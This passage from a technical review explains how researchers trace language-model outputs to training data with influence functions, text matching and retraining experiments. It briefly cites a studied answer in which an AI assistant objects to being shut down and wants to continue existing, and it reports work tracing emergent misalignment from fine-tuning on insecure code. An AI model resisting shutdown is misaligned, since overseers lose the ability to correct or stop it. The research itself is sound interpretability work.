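A method's accuracy on a small collection may not hold on a large one. TRAK, an earlier method, had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 when it had to find the sentence that states a fact among about 300 candidates. (A score of 1 would mean that such a sentence always came first.) When Chang and colleagues used TRAK to search 19.6 million sentences, its score fell to 0.001.

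The other large computation is the training gradients, which for a whole corpus takes about as much work as training the model did. Grosse and colleagues first tried using keyword search to select 10,000 candidates per query, but this excludes documents that are related in meaning but share few words with the query. For most of their results, they instead scored a large random sample of documents for many queries at once. Chang and colleagues compute each gradient only once and store it in compressed form. This let them search the full training data of an 8-billion-parameter model, 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages.

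### How concentrated influence is

Influence scores are the most direct evidence of how widely a model draws on its training data. In Grosse and colleagues' 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of documents held between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied EK-FAC to two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and reported that the top 5% of positively scored documents held about 20%.

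The breadth formula gives an upper limit for each figure. Breadth is greatest if influence is spread evenly within the top group and evenly within the rest.

| Query or study | Top group | Its share of positive influence | Highest possible breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues, least concentrated query | 1% | 12% | 82% of documents |
| Grosse and colleagues, most concentrated query | 1% | 52% | 18% of documents |
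| Ruis and colleagues | 5% | about 20% | 87% of documents |

People could quote the same numbers as evidence that influence is concentrated or that it is widely spread. If 1% of documents account for 52% of the influence, each has on average 52 times the influence it would have under an equal split. But in a scan of 5 million documents, 1% is 50,000, and the other 48% of the influence comes from the rest. By either study's figures, a typical answer doesn't come from a handful of sources.

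The true breadth could be far below these limits, because the shares leave out negative scores. Suppose ten documents each raise the answer's log probability by 1, 500 others each raise it by 0.1, and another 500 each lower it by 0.1. The positive scores add up to 60, and the ten documents account for only 17% of that. But the other 1,000 cancel out, so the ten explain the entire net effect. Grosse and colleagues suspect that their figures understate concentration for this reason.

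The highest-ranked documents provide a check that doesn't depend on this total. Ruis and colleagues found that influence among the top 500 falls roughly as a power of rank, with an exponent of about −0.35. The 500th document therefore has about 11% as much influence as the first, and the breadth within this group is about 457 out of 500. So there is no sharp boundary between a few real sources and the rest.

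Individual documents also have small influence scores. On the scale Grosse and colleagues use, a score of 1 means that one more copy of the document would multiply the answer's probability by *e*, or about 2.7. For eight queries they plotted in the 52-billion-parameter model, no document reached 1 and few exceeded 0.1. Famous quotations are a partial exception. When the model completed the Gettysburg Address, the top 100 documents all contained nearly the same passage, though the influence was still spread across many copies.

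### From shared words to shared themes

Larger models seem to depend more on what training documents are about and less on their exact wording. Grosse and colleagues studied an answer in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down and says it would like to continue existing. In their smallest model, with 810 million parameters, the most influential documents only shared phrases with the answer. One was about a government with "no right to continue existing". In the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential document was a scene from a science-fiction novel in which the computer Hal asks the crew why they have to leave. Another influential document described a man dying of thirst in a desert.

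A word problem about selling hair clips showed the same change. An influential document for the small model was a legal text about elevator clips, while one for the large model explained how to average the number of friends in a group. English documents that influenced an English answer had almost no influence on its Korean or Turkish translation in the smallest model, but their influence on the translations grew with model size.

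Individual documents may also matter less in a larger model, though the evidence for this is a single example, not a measured trend. In that example, about whether an AI should trade some safety for helpfulness, the top document shown had a score of 0.681 in the smallest model and 0.126 in the largest. A second copy of that document would nearly double the answer's probability in the smallest model and raise it by 13% in the largest.

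Wording still mattered in the largest model. A document influenced the completion "The first President of the United States was George Washington" only if it mentioned the office before the name. When the researchers wrote test documents with the order reversed, the influence fell almost to zero.

### Facts and reasoning

Ruis and colleagues compared 40 factual questions per model with 40 reasoning questions on simple arithmetic, the slope of a line or linear equations. They scored 5 million documents of 512 tokens each. To compare answers of different lengths, they divided each score by the negative log probability of the answer.

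For factual questions, a document stating the answer appeared among the top 500 for 55% of the smaller model's questions and 30% of the larger model's, which were more obscure. For reasoning questions, the answer appeared there only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. Gaps in the sample don't fully explain this, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the sample included documents containing answers to individual steps, but they ranked below the top 500.

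The documents behind the reasoning answers tended to show a method instead. For the slope questions, texts or code explaining how to calculate a slope reached the top 100 for 16 of 20 questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger. The same documents also influenced the answers to many questions. In the smaller model, the scores for two different slope questions had an average correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.06 for two factual questions. To check whether similar phrasing explained this, the researchers wrote questions such as "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" One of these had an average correlation of only 0.05 with the real slope questions.

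The evidence is weaker for linear equations. Only 34 of the 190 pairs of these questions correlated more strongly than the best match with a question of another kind, and Ruis and colleagues attribute most of the similarity to superficial features. Even among slope questions, correlations were highest when the model also laid out its steps in the same format.

They conclude that models rely less on each document when reasoning and draw on a more general set. Total influence, relative to the information in the answer, was usually lower for reasoning than for facts. In the larger model, influence was also slightly more concentrated for reasoning. Reasoning answers therefore depended less on the sampled documents but did not draw on more of them. The difference in concentration may be noise, as the top document for the most concentrated slope question was about a lunar eclipse in 1946.

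For 36 prompts that both models answered, the models' document scores had an average correlation of 0.02. Ruis and colleagues see this as a sign that models of different sizes rely on very different data. Estimation error in the scores could also produce such a low correlation, and the comparison doesn't show which explanation is correct.

Chang and colleagues found that the documents that influence a factual answer often don't state the fact. BM25, a standard keyword search, was better than TrackStar at finding passages that support the answer, but worse at finding passages that contribute to it. The researchers measured contribution by training the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and recording how much the probability of the correct answer rose. Some influential passages only made a name or a type of answer more familiar. The two rankings grew more alike in larger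 models and with more training.

### Influence on a concept

All these scores explain the probability of one particular answer, including its incidental wording. Explaining why a model flatters its users would therefore mean covering every way of phrasing flattery. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the answer with a direction v inside the model that represents the behavior, such as a probe or a sparse autoencoder feature. The query gradient becomes the gradient of v·a(x), where a(x) is the model's internal vector for a test input x, and the rest of the formula stays the same.

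They also derive cheaper versions step by step. Dropping the curvature, and then the terms that describe how the parameters affect the internal vectors, leaves

score(z) = v · ∇ₐL(z)

where ∇ₐL(z) is the gradient of the document's loss with respect to the model's internal vector. The cheapest version, the *vector filter*, uses v·a(z), which only measures how strongly the document itself activates the concept. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 documents, compared with 1,161 for an ordinary influence function. But Kowal and colleagues point out that a document can activate the concept strongly while resembling what the model already writes, in which case training on it would change little. The vector filter thus measures a document's content more than its effect.

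They tested the methods on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow material, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Concept influence was the best of four methods at selecting the examples responsible for "evil" answers. However, the result depends on how well the direction v represents the intended concept. If v represents a hostile tone instead of harmful intent, the map will highlight documents that sound hostile.

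### Low-rank storage and distilled encoders

Other recent work makes tracing faster. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) builds on methods that compress each layer's gradient to a small matrix and store it. In a test of these methods with a small model and 233,000 training examples, loading the matrices took 96% of the time needed to answer queries. LoRIF instead stores a column and a row whose product approximates the matrix, which reduces a 32 × 32 matrix from 1,024 numbers to 64. It also keeps only the directions in which the curvature is large. In the same test, LoRIF answered 1,000 queries in 7 seconds instead of 211.

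This approximation loses some information, but it saves enough space to start with a larger matrix, which improved the scores more than storing a small one exactly. LoRIF scaled to a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million training examples. In comparisons at similar quality, it used up to 20 times less storage than a leading earlier method. The training examples were all from fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that LoRIF can trace the knowledge of a model this large to its pretraining data.

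Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, simplify LoRIF further by leaving out the curvature and using only the last four blocks of layers. They processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight high-end chips. In a test on emergent misalignment, they compared the gradients of secure and insecure code with those of harmful answers on unrelated topics. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a secure one 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model and 60.4% in a Qwen model (chance is 50%). Gradients can apparently link texts that look nothing alike, though the link was weak in the Qwen model.

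Reddy and colleagues restricted their analysis to four blocks, a number they chose with a test on mathematics problems, so they may have missed other kinds of connections. Grosse and colleagues found influence spread about evenly over the layers of their largest model, with the most abstract connections in the middle and closer matches in wording near the top and bottom.

*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) avoids computing gradients for most documents by training a small text encoder to predict gradient similarities calculated on a modest set of examples. The encoder turns each new document into a list of numbers that can be compared directly with the query's. This was 35 times faster than computing gradients on the 4-billion-parameter target model. Accuracy dropped sharply on types of text that were not in the encoder's training data, and the gradient similarities it is trained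 to predict already omit the curvature. AirRep, an earlier encoder, was instead trained on the measured results of thousands of small training runs, so it takes more work to set up but is based on actual training effects.

### Matching the wording

If the training data is public, it is far easier to search it for the model's exact words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes their training data. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. This puts all copies of a phrase next to each other, so a search can find them among a trillion tokens by halving the list about 40 times. OLMoTrace looks for the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the corpus, then uses BM25 to rank the documents that contain them.

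A phrase match proves that the words were in the training data, which no influence score can do. It doesn't show that the model would have answered differently without that document. The phrase may be common, or the model may have put the words together itself. The search also misses documents that taught the model the same fact in other words. Ruis and colleagues often found the answers to English questions in influential documents in Spanish or Portuguese, which share almost no phrases with the English answer.

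Small changes in wording can break a match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, its mean reciprocal rank was 30 to 45 percentage points below a competing method's, because each new name split the text into short pieces that many documents share.

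*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the tool to see where OLMo-2-32B's answers to moral questions overlap with its training data. Of the copied tokens, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. The low share for decisions doesn't show that they are original, because a decision is much shorter than the reasoning before it and would contain few of the copied tokens even if the model had copied it whole. A decision of one or two words would also match so many documents that the match would be little evidence of copying.

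### Undisclosed data, samples and training stages

Most developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot compute text matches or influence scores. Ruis and colleagues worked with Cohere's private data, and Grosse and colleagues were mostly at Anthropic, so outsiders cannot fully repeat either study. They can check the results of Chang and colleagues, who trained their own models on a public corpus, but those models are much weaker than the ones people use. The largest answered only 32.4% of the factual questions correctly.

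Scoring only a sample of the training data can also make influence look more widely spread than it is. Ruis and colleagues' 5 million documents contain about 2.5 billion tokens. If a model trained on a trillion tokens, such a sample would include one token in 400, and a fact stated on only ten pages would have a 97.5% chance of being absent from it. The map would then show many weak influences and miss the few strong ones. Ruis and colleagues consider this possibility for reasoning and think it unlikely, because the highest-ranked documents in their sample were clearly relevant and influenced similar questions in similar ways, but this argument is weaker for obscure facts.

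Developers also train models in stages, first pretraining them on general text, then fine-tuning them on example conversations and often using reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores given to its own outputs. Ruis and colleagues took their answers from fine-tuned models but scored only pretraining documents, using gradients from the models before fine-tuning. Grosse and colleagues analyzed responses from a fine-tuned assistant using smaller models that had only been pretrained. LoRIF's largest test covers fine-tuning examples but no pretraining documents. If a model learned the year 1889 from web pages and learned from example conversations to give a short, direct answer, each of these maps would show only one of the two sources.

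## Retraining tests of training-data maps

A high influence score for a document implies that the model would have answered differently without it. Researchers can test this most directly by deleting the document, training a new model and asking it the same question.

Retraining also takes a lot of computing time. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, trained 275 models to check influence scores for 15 patterns of English grammar. Each model had only 67 million parameters, but training them took about 5,700 hours on high-end chips. Computing the scores took 190 hours on less powerful chips. The retraining studies below therefore use models with at most 1.4 billion parameters.

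Results from small models may only partly carry over to larger ones. Dai and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Khaddaj and colleagues in which training data affected small and large models in correlated ways. But Grosse and colleagues found that influential documents share fewer words with the answer as models grow, so the kind of document ranked as most influential can change with model size.

### What influence scores estimate

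For simple statistical models, influence functions predict the result of retraining well. For neural networks they often don't, and Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch to five causes:

- Retraining usually starts from scratch and can end up far from the finished model, while the formula describes a small move away from it.
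- The constant that makes the curvature invertible also holds the parameters near their current values.
- Developers stop training early, so a comparison that trains to the end also picks up the effect of training for longer.
- The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- Software solves the resulting equations only approximately.

The one-parameter model with documents 1, 2, 3 and 6 illustrates early stopping. Its best θ is 3, but suppose training stopped at 2.4. Removing document 1 and training to the end moves θ to 3.67, a change of 1.27. Training to the end on all four documents would have produced 0.6 of that change.

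Bae and colleagues found that the straight-line approximation and the solver added little error in most networks. The large differences came from the other three causes, which they regard as differences in the question, not mistakes in the answer. In their view, an influence function estimates the effect of minimizing

(1/N) Σᵢ D(yᵢ(θ), yᵢ(θₛ)) − (1/N) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²

where θₛ is the finished model, yᵢ is its output on training example i, and D measures how far that output has moved. The middle term rewards a worse fit to the document z, and the last term penalizes large changes to the parameters. The solution, called the proximal Bregman response, is the finished model after someone has pushed it to unlearn z.

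They compared both targets with influence estimates on five small image classifiers, deleting 20 random training examples one at a time. The estimates' correlation with retraining from scratch ranged from −0.55 to 0.45, and with the proximal response from 0.81 to 0.99. Each correlation is rough because it is based on only 20 deletions, but the difference is too large to be chance. A later survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), also reports that the original formulation performs poorly in practice.

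Unlearning may be close enough for finding mislabeled examples, one of the applications Bae and colleagues have in mind. It is further from the definition of use, which concerns what the model would have been like if it had never been trained on z.

### Random seeds and groups of documents

Retraining with one document removed may be a poor target even when it is feasible. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) showing that the result is very sensitive to randomness in training. Dai and colleagues trained five models on the same sentences in the same order, changing only the starting values, yet the models' accuracy on one pattern averaged 55%, with a standard deviation of almost 9 percentage points. Variation that large would hide the effect of removing one sentence out of 2.4 million. Averaging over many runs would help, but it multiplies the computation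 required.

Scores for single documents also don't measure the combined effect of a group, such as the many web pages that give the year the Eiffel Tower was built. Adding up the scores is unreliable because they depend on a linear approximation, and Bae and colleagues found that its error rose sharply as they removed more examples. Experiments that remove thousands of sentences together are therefore more informative.

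### Removing data with a known property

Sindlinger and colleagues chose a property they could locate in the training data. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that carry the property. If only the first model got a test item right, they took this as a sign that it had learned the item from the removed sentences, and checked whether influence scores pointed to those sentences.

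The models used the GPT-2 architecture, with 125 or 356 million parameters, and read between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. Four of the properties were grammatical, each tested with pairs of sentences such as these:

- Quantifiers after "there": "There are few cars", not "There are all cars"
- Reflexives: "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself"
- Words that need a negation or something similar: "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore"
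- Word order in questions: "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?"

The other property was a fact linking two names, such as Warsaw and Poland. A fact counted as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first in three different wordings. The researchers used only facts whose two names appear together in at least ten sentences.

Sentences were ranked by their influence on the correct version minus their influence on the wrong one. A hit is a top-ten sentence that has the property. The table shows results for the largest training run on each corpus.

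| Property | Accuracy with all data | Accuracy after removal | Hits in top ten, best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| Words that need a negation | 86.0% | 54.0% | 51% |
| Word order in questions | 58.7% | 44.5% | 50% |
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |

K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without its final correction, did best on grammar, and TrackStar did best on facts. Gradient similarity was the weakest overall. The 86% figure comes from only 69 of 1,000 sentence pairs, because the filtered model still got most of the others right.

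Many of the misses may still have been relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". The hits were often worded much like the test sentence. In the largest run, 96% of the hits for reflexives contained the same reflexive as the test sentence, so they provide little evidence that the scores detect the general rule.

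For Wikipedia facts, 19% of K-FAC's top ten results mentioned both names, and 66% mentioned just one. Only a tiny fraction of the roughly 5 million sentences it ranked contain both names, so 19% is far above chance. Some of the other results look like side effects of the method. About 22% were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to rescaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight.

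### The comparison with keyword search

BM25, the keyword search, had a 100% hit rate on reflexives. It matched the best influence method on word order in questions and did worse on everything else.

Keyword search probably got a perfect score because of how the test was built. Sindlinger and colleagues identified reflexive sentences by searching for reflexive words. The two sentences in a test pair differ only in the reflexive, so subtracting one keyword score from the other leaves a search for "himself", which is almost the same rule that defined a hit. With "anymore", the pair differs in the negation instead, so the subtraction removes "anymore", the word that matters.

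A similar problem arises with facts. Subtracting "Paris is in Germany" from "Paris is in France" leaves only "France", so BM25 ranks any sentence about France highly. BM25 did much better when the researchers ranked by the correct sentence alone. Its poor result on facts therefore doesn't overturn Chang and colleagues' earlier finding that keyword search is better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact.

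### Removing what the scores select

Dai and colleagues ran the experiment in the other direction, using influence scores to choose which sentences to remove and then measuring how much worse the retrained models did. They studied indirect evidence, meaning sentences that help a model learn a grammatical pattern without containing it. For each pattern, they filtered out the sentences that contain it and selected the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. Each new model started from the same initial weights as its original and was trained on the remaining sentences in the same order, which removes much of the noise from random seeds.

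They compared removing the influential sentences with removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more for all 15 patterns in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences selected for one pattern typically lowered accuracy on that pattern by 11.4 points, but on any other pattern by only 0.3.

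For five patterns, the corpus also contained at least 60,000 sentences of direct evidence to remove. The table gives average accuracy in percent after each removal.

| Pattern | Nothing removed | Random | Keyword search | Direct evidence | Influential indirect evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular and plural verbs | 92.6 | 93.1 | 93.0 | 92.3 | 89.9 |
| Passives | 86.9 | 86.6 | 86.5 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
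| Agreement across a phrase ("a sketch of lights doesn't") | 90.1 | 90.1 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 80.4 |
| Agreement across a relative clause | 73.6 | 76.5 | 78.2 | 69.1 | 64.2 |
| "More than" and "at least" | 74.6 | 72.5 | 74.3 | 71.3 | 40.1 |

Sentences that shared many words with the test items were no more important than random ones here. This is the best evidence so far that influence scores can find important sentences that keyword search misses. The results in the direct-evidence column are less surprising than they look, because those sentences were a random sample of the direct evidence, while the indirect-evidence sentences were selected by influence score as the strongest of their kind.

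Some of the drops are too large to be explained only by the model no longer knowing the pattern, since a model that knows nothing should choose correctly about half the time. For pairs like "It's herself who Karen criticized" and "It's herself who criticized Karen", accuracy fell from 55% to 6%, so the retrained models nearly always preferred the wrong sentence. This reversal could happen because the procedure removes the training sentences that push the model most strongly toward the right answer and keeps those that push it the other way. The test sentences also come from a few templates, and the removed sentences may have affected preferences about those templates more than grammar in general. Dai and colleagues raise this possibility for patterns the models had barely learned.

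The division between direct and indirect evidence is also imprecise. The filter for phrases like "this sketch" and "these sketches" matched only nouns on a fixed list, so "those products" counted as indirect evidence even though it follows the same rule. The researchers did not check by hand how often this happened.

For two patterns, the paper also reports the results of removing only the top 20,000 of the 60,000 sentences. Scores fell by 5.4 points instead of 8.6 for one pattern and by 1.9 instead of 3.2 for the other. The top third of the sentences thus accounted for about 60% of the drop. Support for these patterns is spread unevenly over tens of thousands of sentences.

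### Inferring influence from subsets

Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, apply ContextCite's idea of random subsets to training data, but replace the costly retraining with a simulation:

1. Assign every training example to a few of several hundred random subsets.
2. For each subset, learn a small adjustment to the finished model's outputs. It should improve predictions on that subset and leave other predictions alone.
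3. Apply each adjustment to the test text and record how the loss changes.
4. Use LASSO to find a small set of examples whose membership in the subsets explains those changes.

The adjustments never use a retrained model, so retraining serves only to test the predictions. For this test, the researchers used 256 subsets of the pretraining data for each of four models, with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters. STRIDE's predictions had a linear datamodeling score (LDS) between 0.16 and 0.18, out of a possible 1. AirRep scored 0.14 to 0.16 on the three smaller models, and LoGRA, a gradient method, scored 0.11 to 0.13 on all four. STRIDE did best and took under ten hours on the largest model, but all the scores are low. Noise in the retrained models may be part of the reason, since no method can predict differences that come from the random seed.

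Another test used leaked exam questions. Dagli and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on text that included 100 copies of certain math problems, which raised its accuracy on those problems to between 82% and 90%. LoGRA gave the leaked text an extreme score for 62% of the problems, and combining it with STRIDE raised this to 74%. Both figures count strongly negative scores as extreme. In one model, LoGRA placed the leaked text among the most negative examples for 12 of 45 problems, which would imply that memorizing a problem had made the model worse at it. AirRep found 92% of the copies, but it found them just as easily when the model had not memorized the problem, so it was detecting matching text rather than an effect of training.

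For the pretrained models, STRIDE typically gave a nonzero score to only 53 to 56 examples per query, out of more than a million. This doesn't show that influence is narrow, because STRIDE uses LASSO, which is designed to return few nonzero scores. With fine-tuning data and other settings, the typical count was between 17,000 and 81,000, which doesn't measure the breadth of influence either.

### Facts that survive without their sentences

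Sindlinger and colleagues' result on facts seems to point the other way. Removing the sentences behind the facts lowered accuracy by only 3.7 points on Common Corpus and 3.2 on Wikipedia. If a model can lose those sentences and still answer, its knowledge might rest on faint traces across the whole corpus. The counts behind the averages make this less convincing:

| Training data | Facts the full model knew | Lost after removal | Kept | Newly correct |
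|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus, 1.3 billion tokens | 73 | 40 | 33 | 12 |
| Common Corpus, 5.6 billion tokens | 113 | 52 | 61 | 30 |
| Wikipedia, 4.8 billion tokens | 659 | 261 | 398 | 158 |

The full Wikipedia model got only 20.5% of the facts right, so its accuracy could not have fallen by more than 20.5 points. The retrained model got 40% of the facts that model had right wrong, but 158 newly correct answers offset most of the loss. The researchers think removing some names also removed competing answers. For instance, with fewer sentences about Warsaw, the model can correctly answer "Prague" for the capital of the Czech Republic.

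The 158 gains may also be due to chance, because the researchers trained each model only once and gave the two models their data in different orders. If all the gains were due to chance, a similar number of the losses probably were too, and removing the data would have caused the loss of only about 100 facts, or 16% of those the original model got right. If none of the gains were due to chance, the removal caused the full 40% loss. Training a second model on all the data would show how many answers change by chance.

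Imperfect filtering could explain why some facts survived. Names have many forms, and the filter may have missed some. The researchers checked two of their grammatical filters by hand and found that the filters had missed 22% and 38% of the relevant sentences, but there is no such figure for facts.

The model may also have guessed well. Each question has about 32 possible answers on average, and a model that has often read "London" may rank it first as a birthplace for almost anyone. The filter makes this explanation more plausible because it removed more than the sentences that mention both names. If a name occurs in fewer than 30,000 sentences, the filter also removed every sentence it could find that mentions that name alone. If a model still gives the right birthplace for a person whose name has practically vanished from its training data, faint traces of that person can't be the reason.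 The model could be guessing from the form of the name or choosing a common answer.

Changing the scoring rule also shows that many of the "known" facts were not firmly known. The main results add up the log probabilities of all the tokens in a sentence, which favors short answers. When the researchers divided by length instead, the Wikipedia model's accuracy before removal fell from 20.5% to 7.9%. Removal then lowered it by only 0.8 points, and on Common Corpus, accuracy rose from 7.4% to 8.9% after removal.

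Guessing would also explain why most of the top ten sentences mention only one of the two names. Training on a sentence that mentions only London makes the model more likely to answer "London" to any question about a place, including the one being tested. An influence map would then correctly show that many such sentences raised the answer's probability, but they would have taught the model to favor "London" as an answer rather than taught it the fact. Asking the same questions about invented people would help distinguish guessing from knowledge. If the model answers "London" just as often for them, its correct answers about real people are not evidence that knowledge of those people was spread across the corpus.
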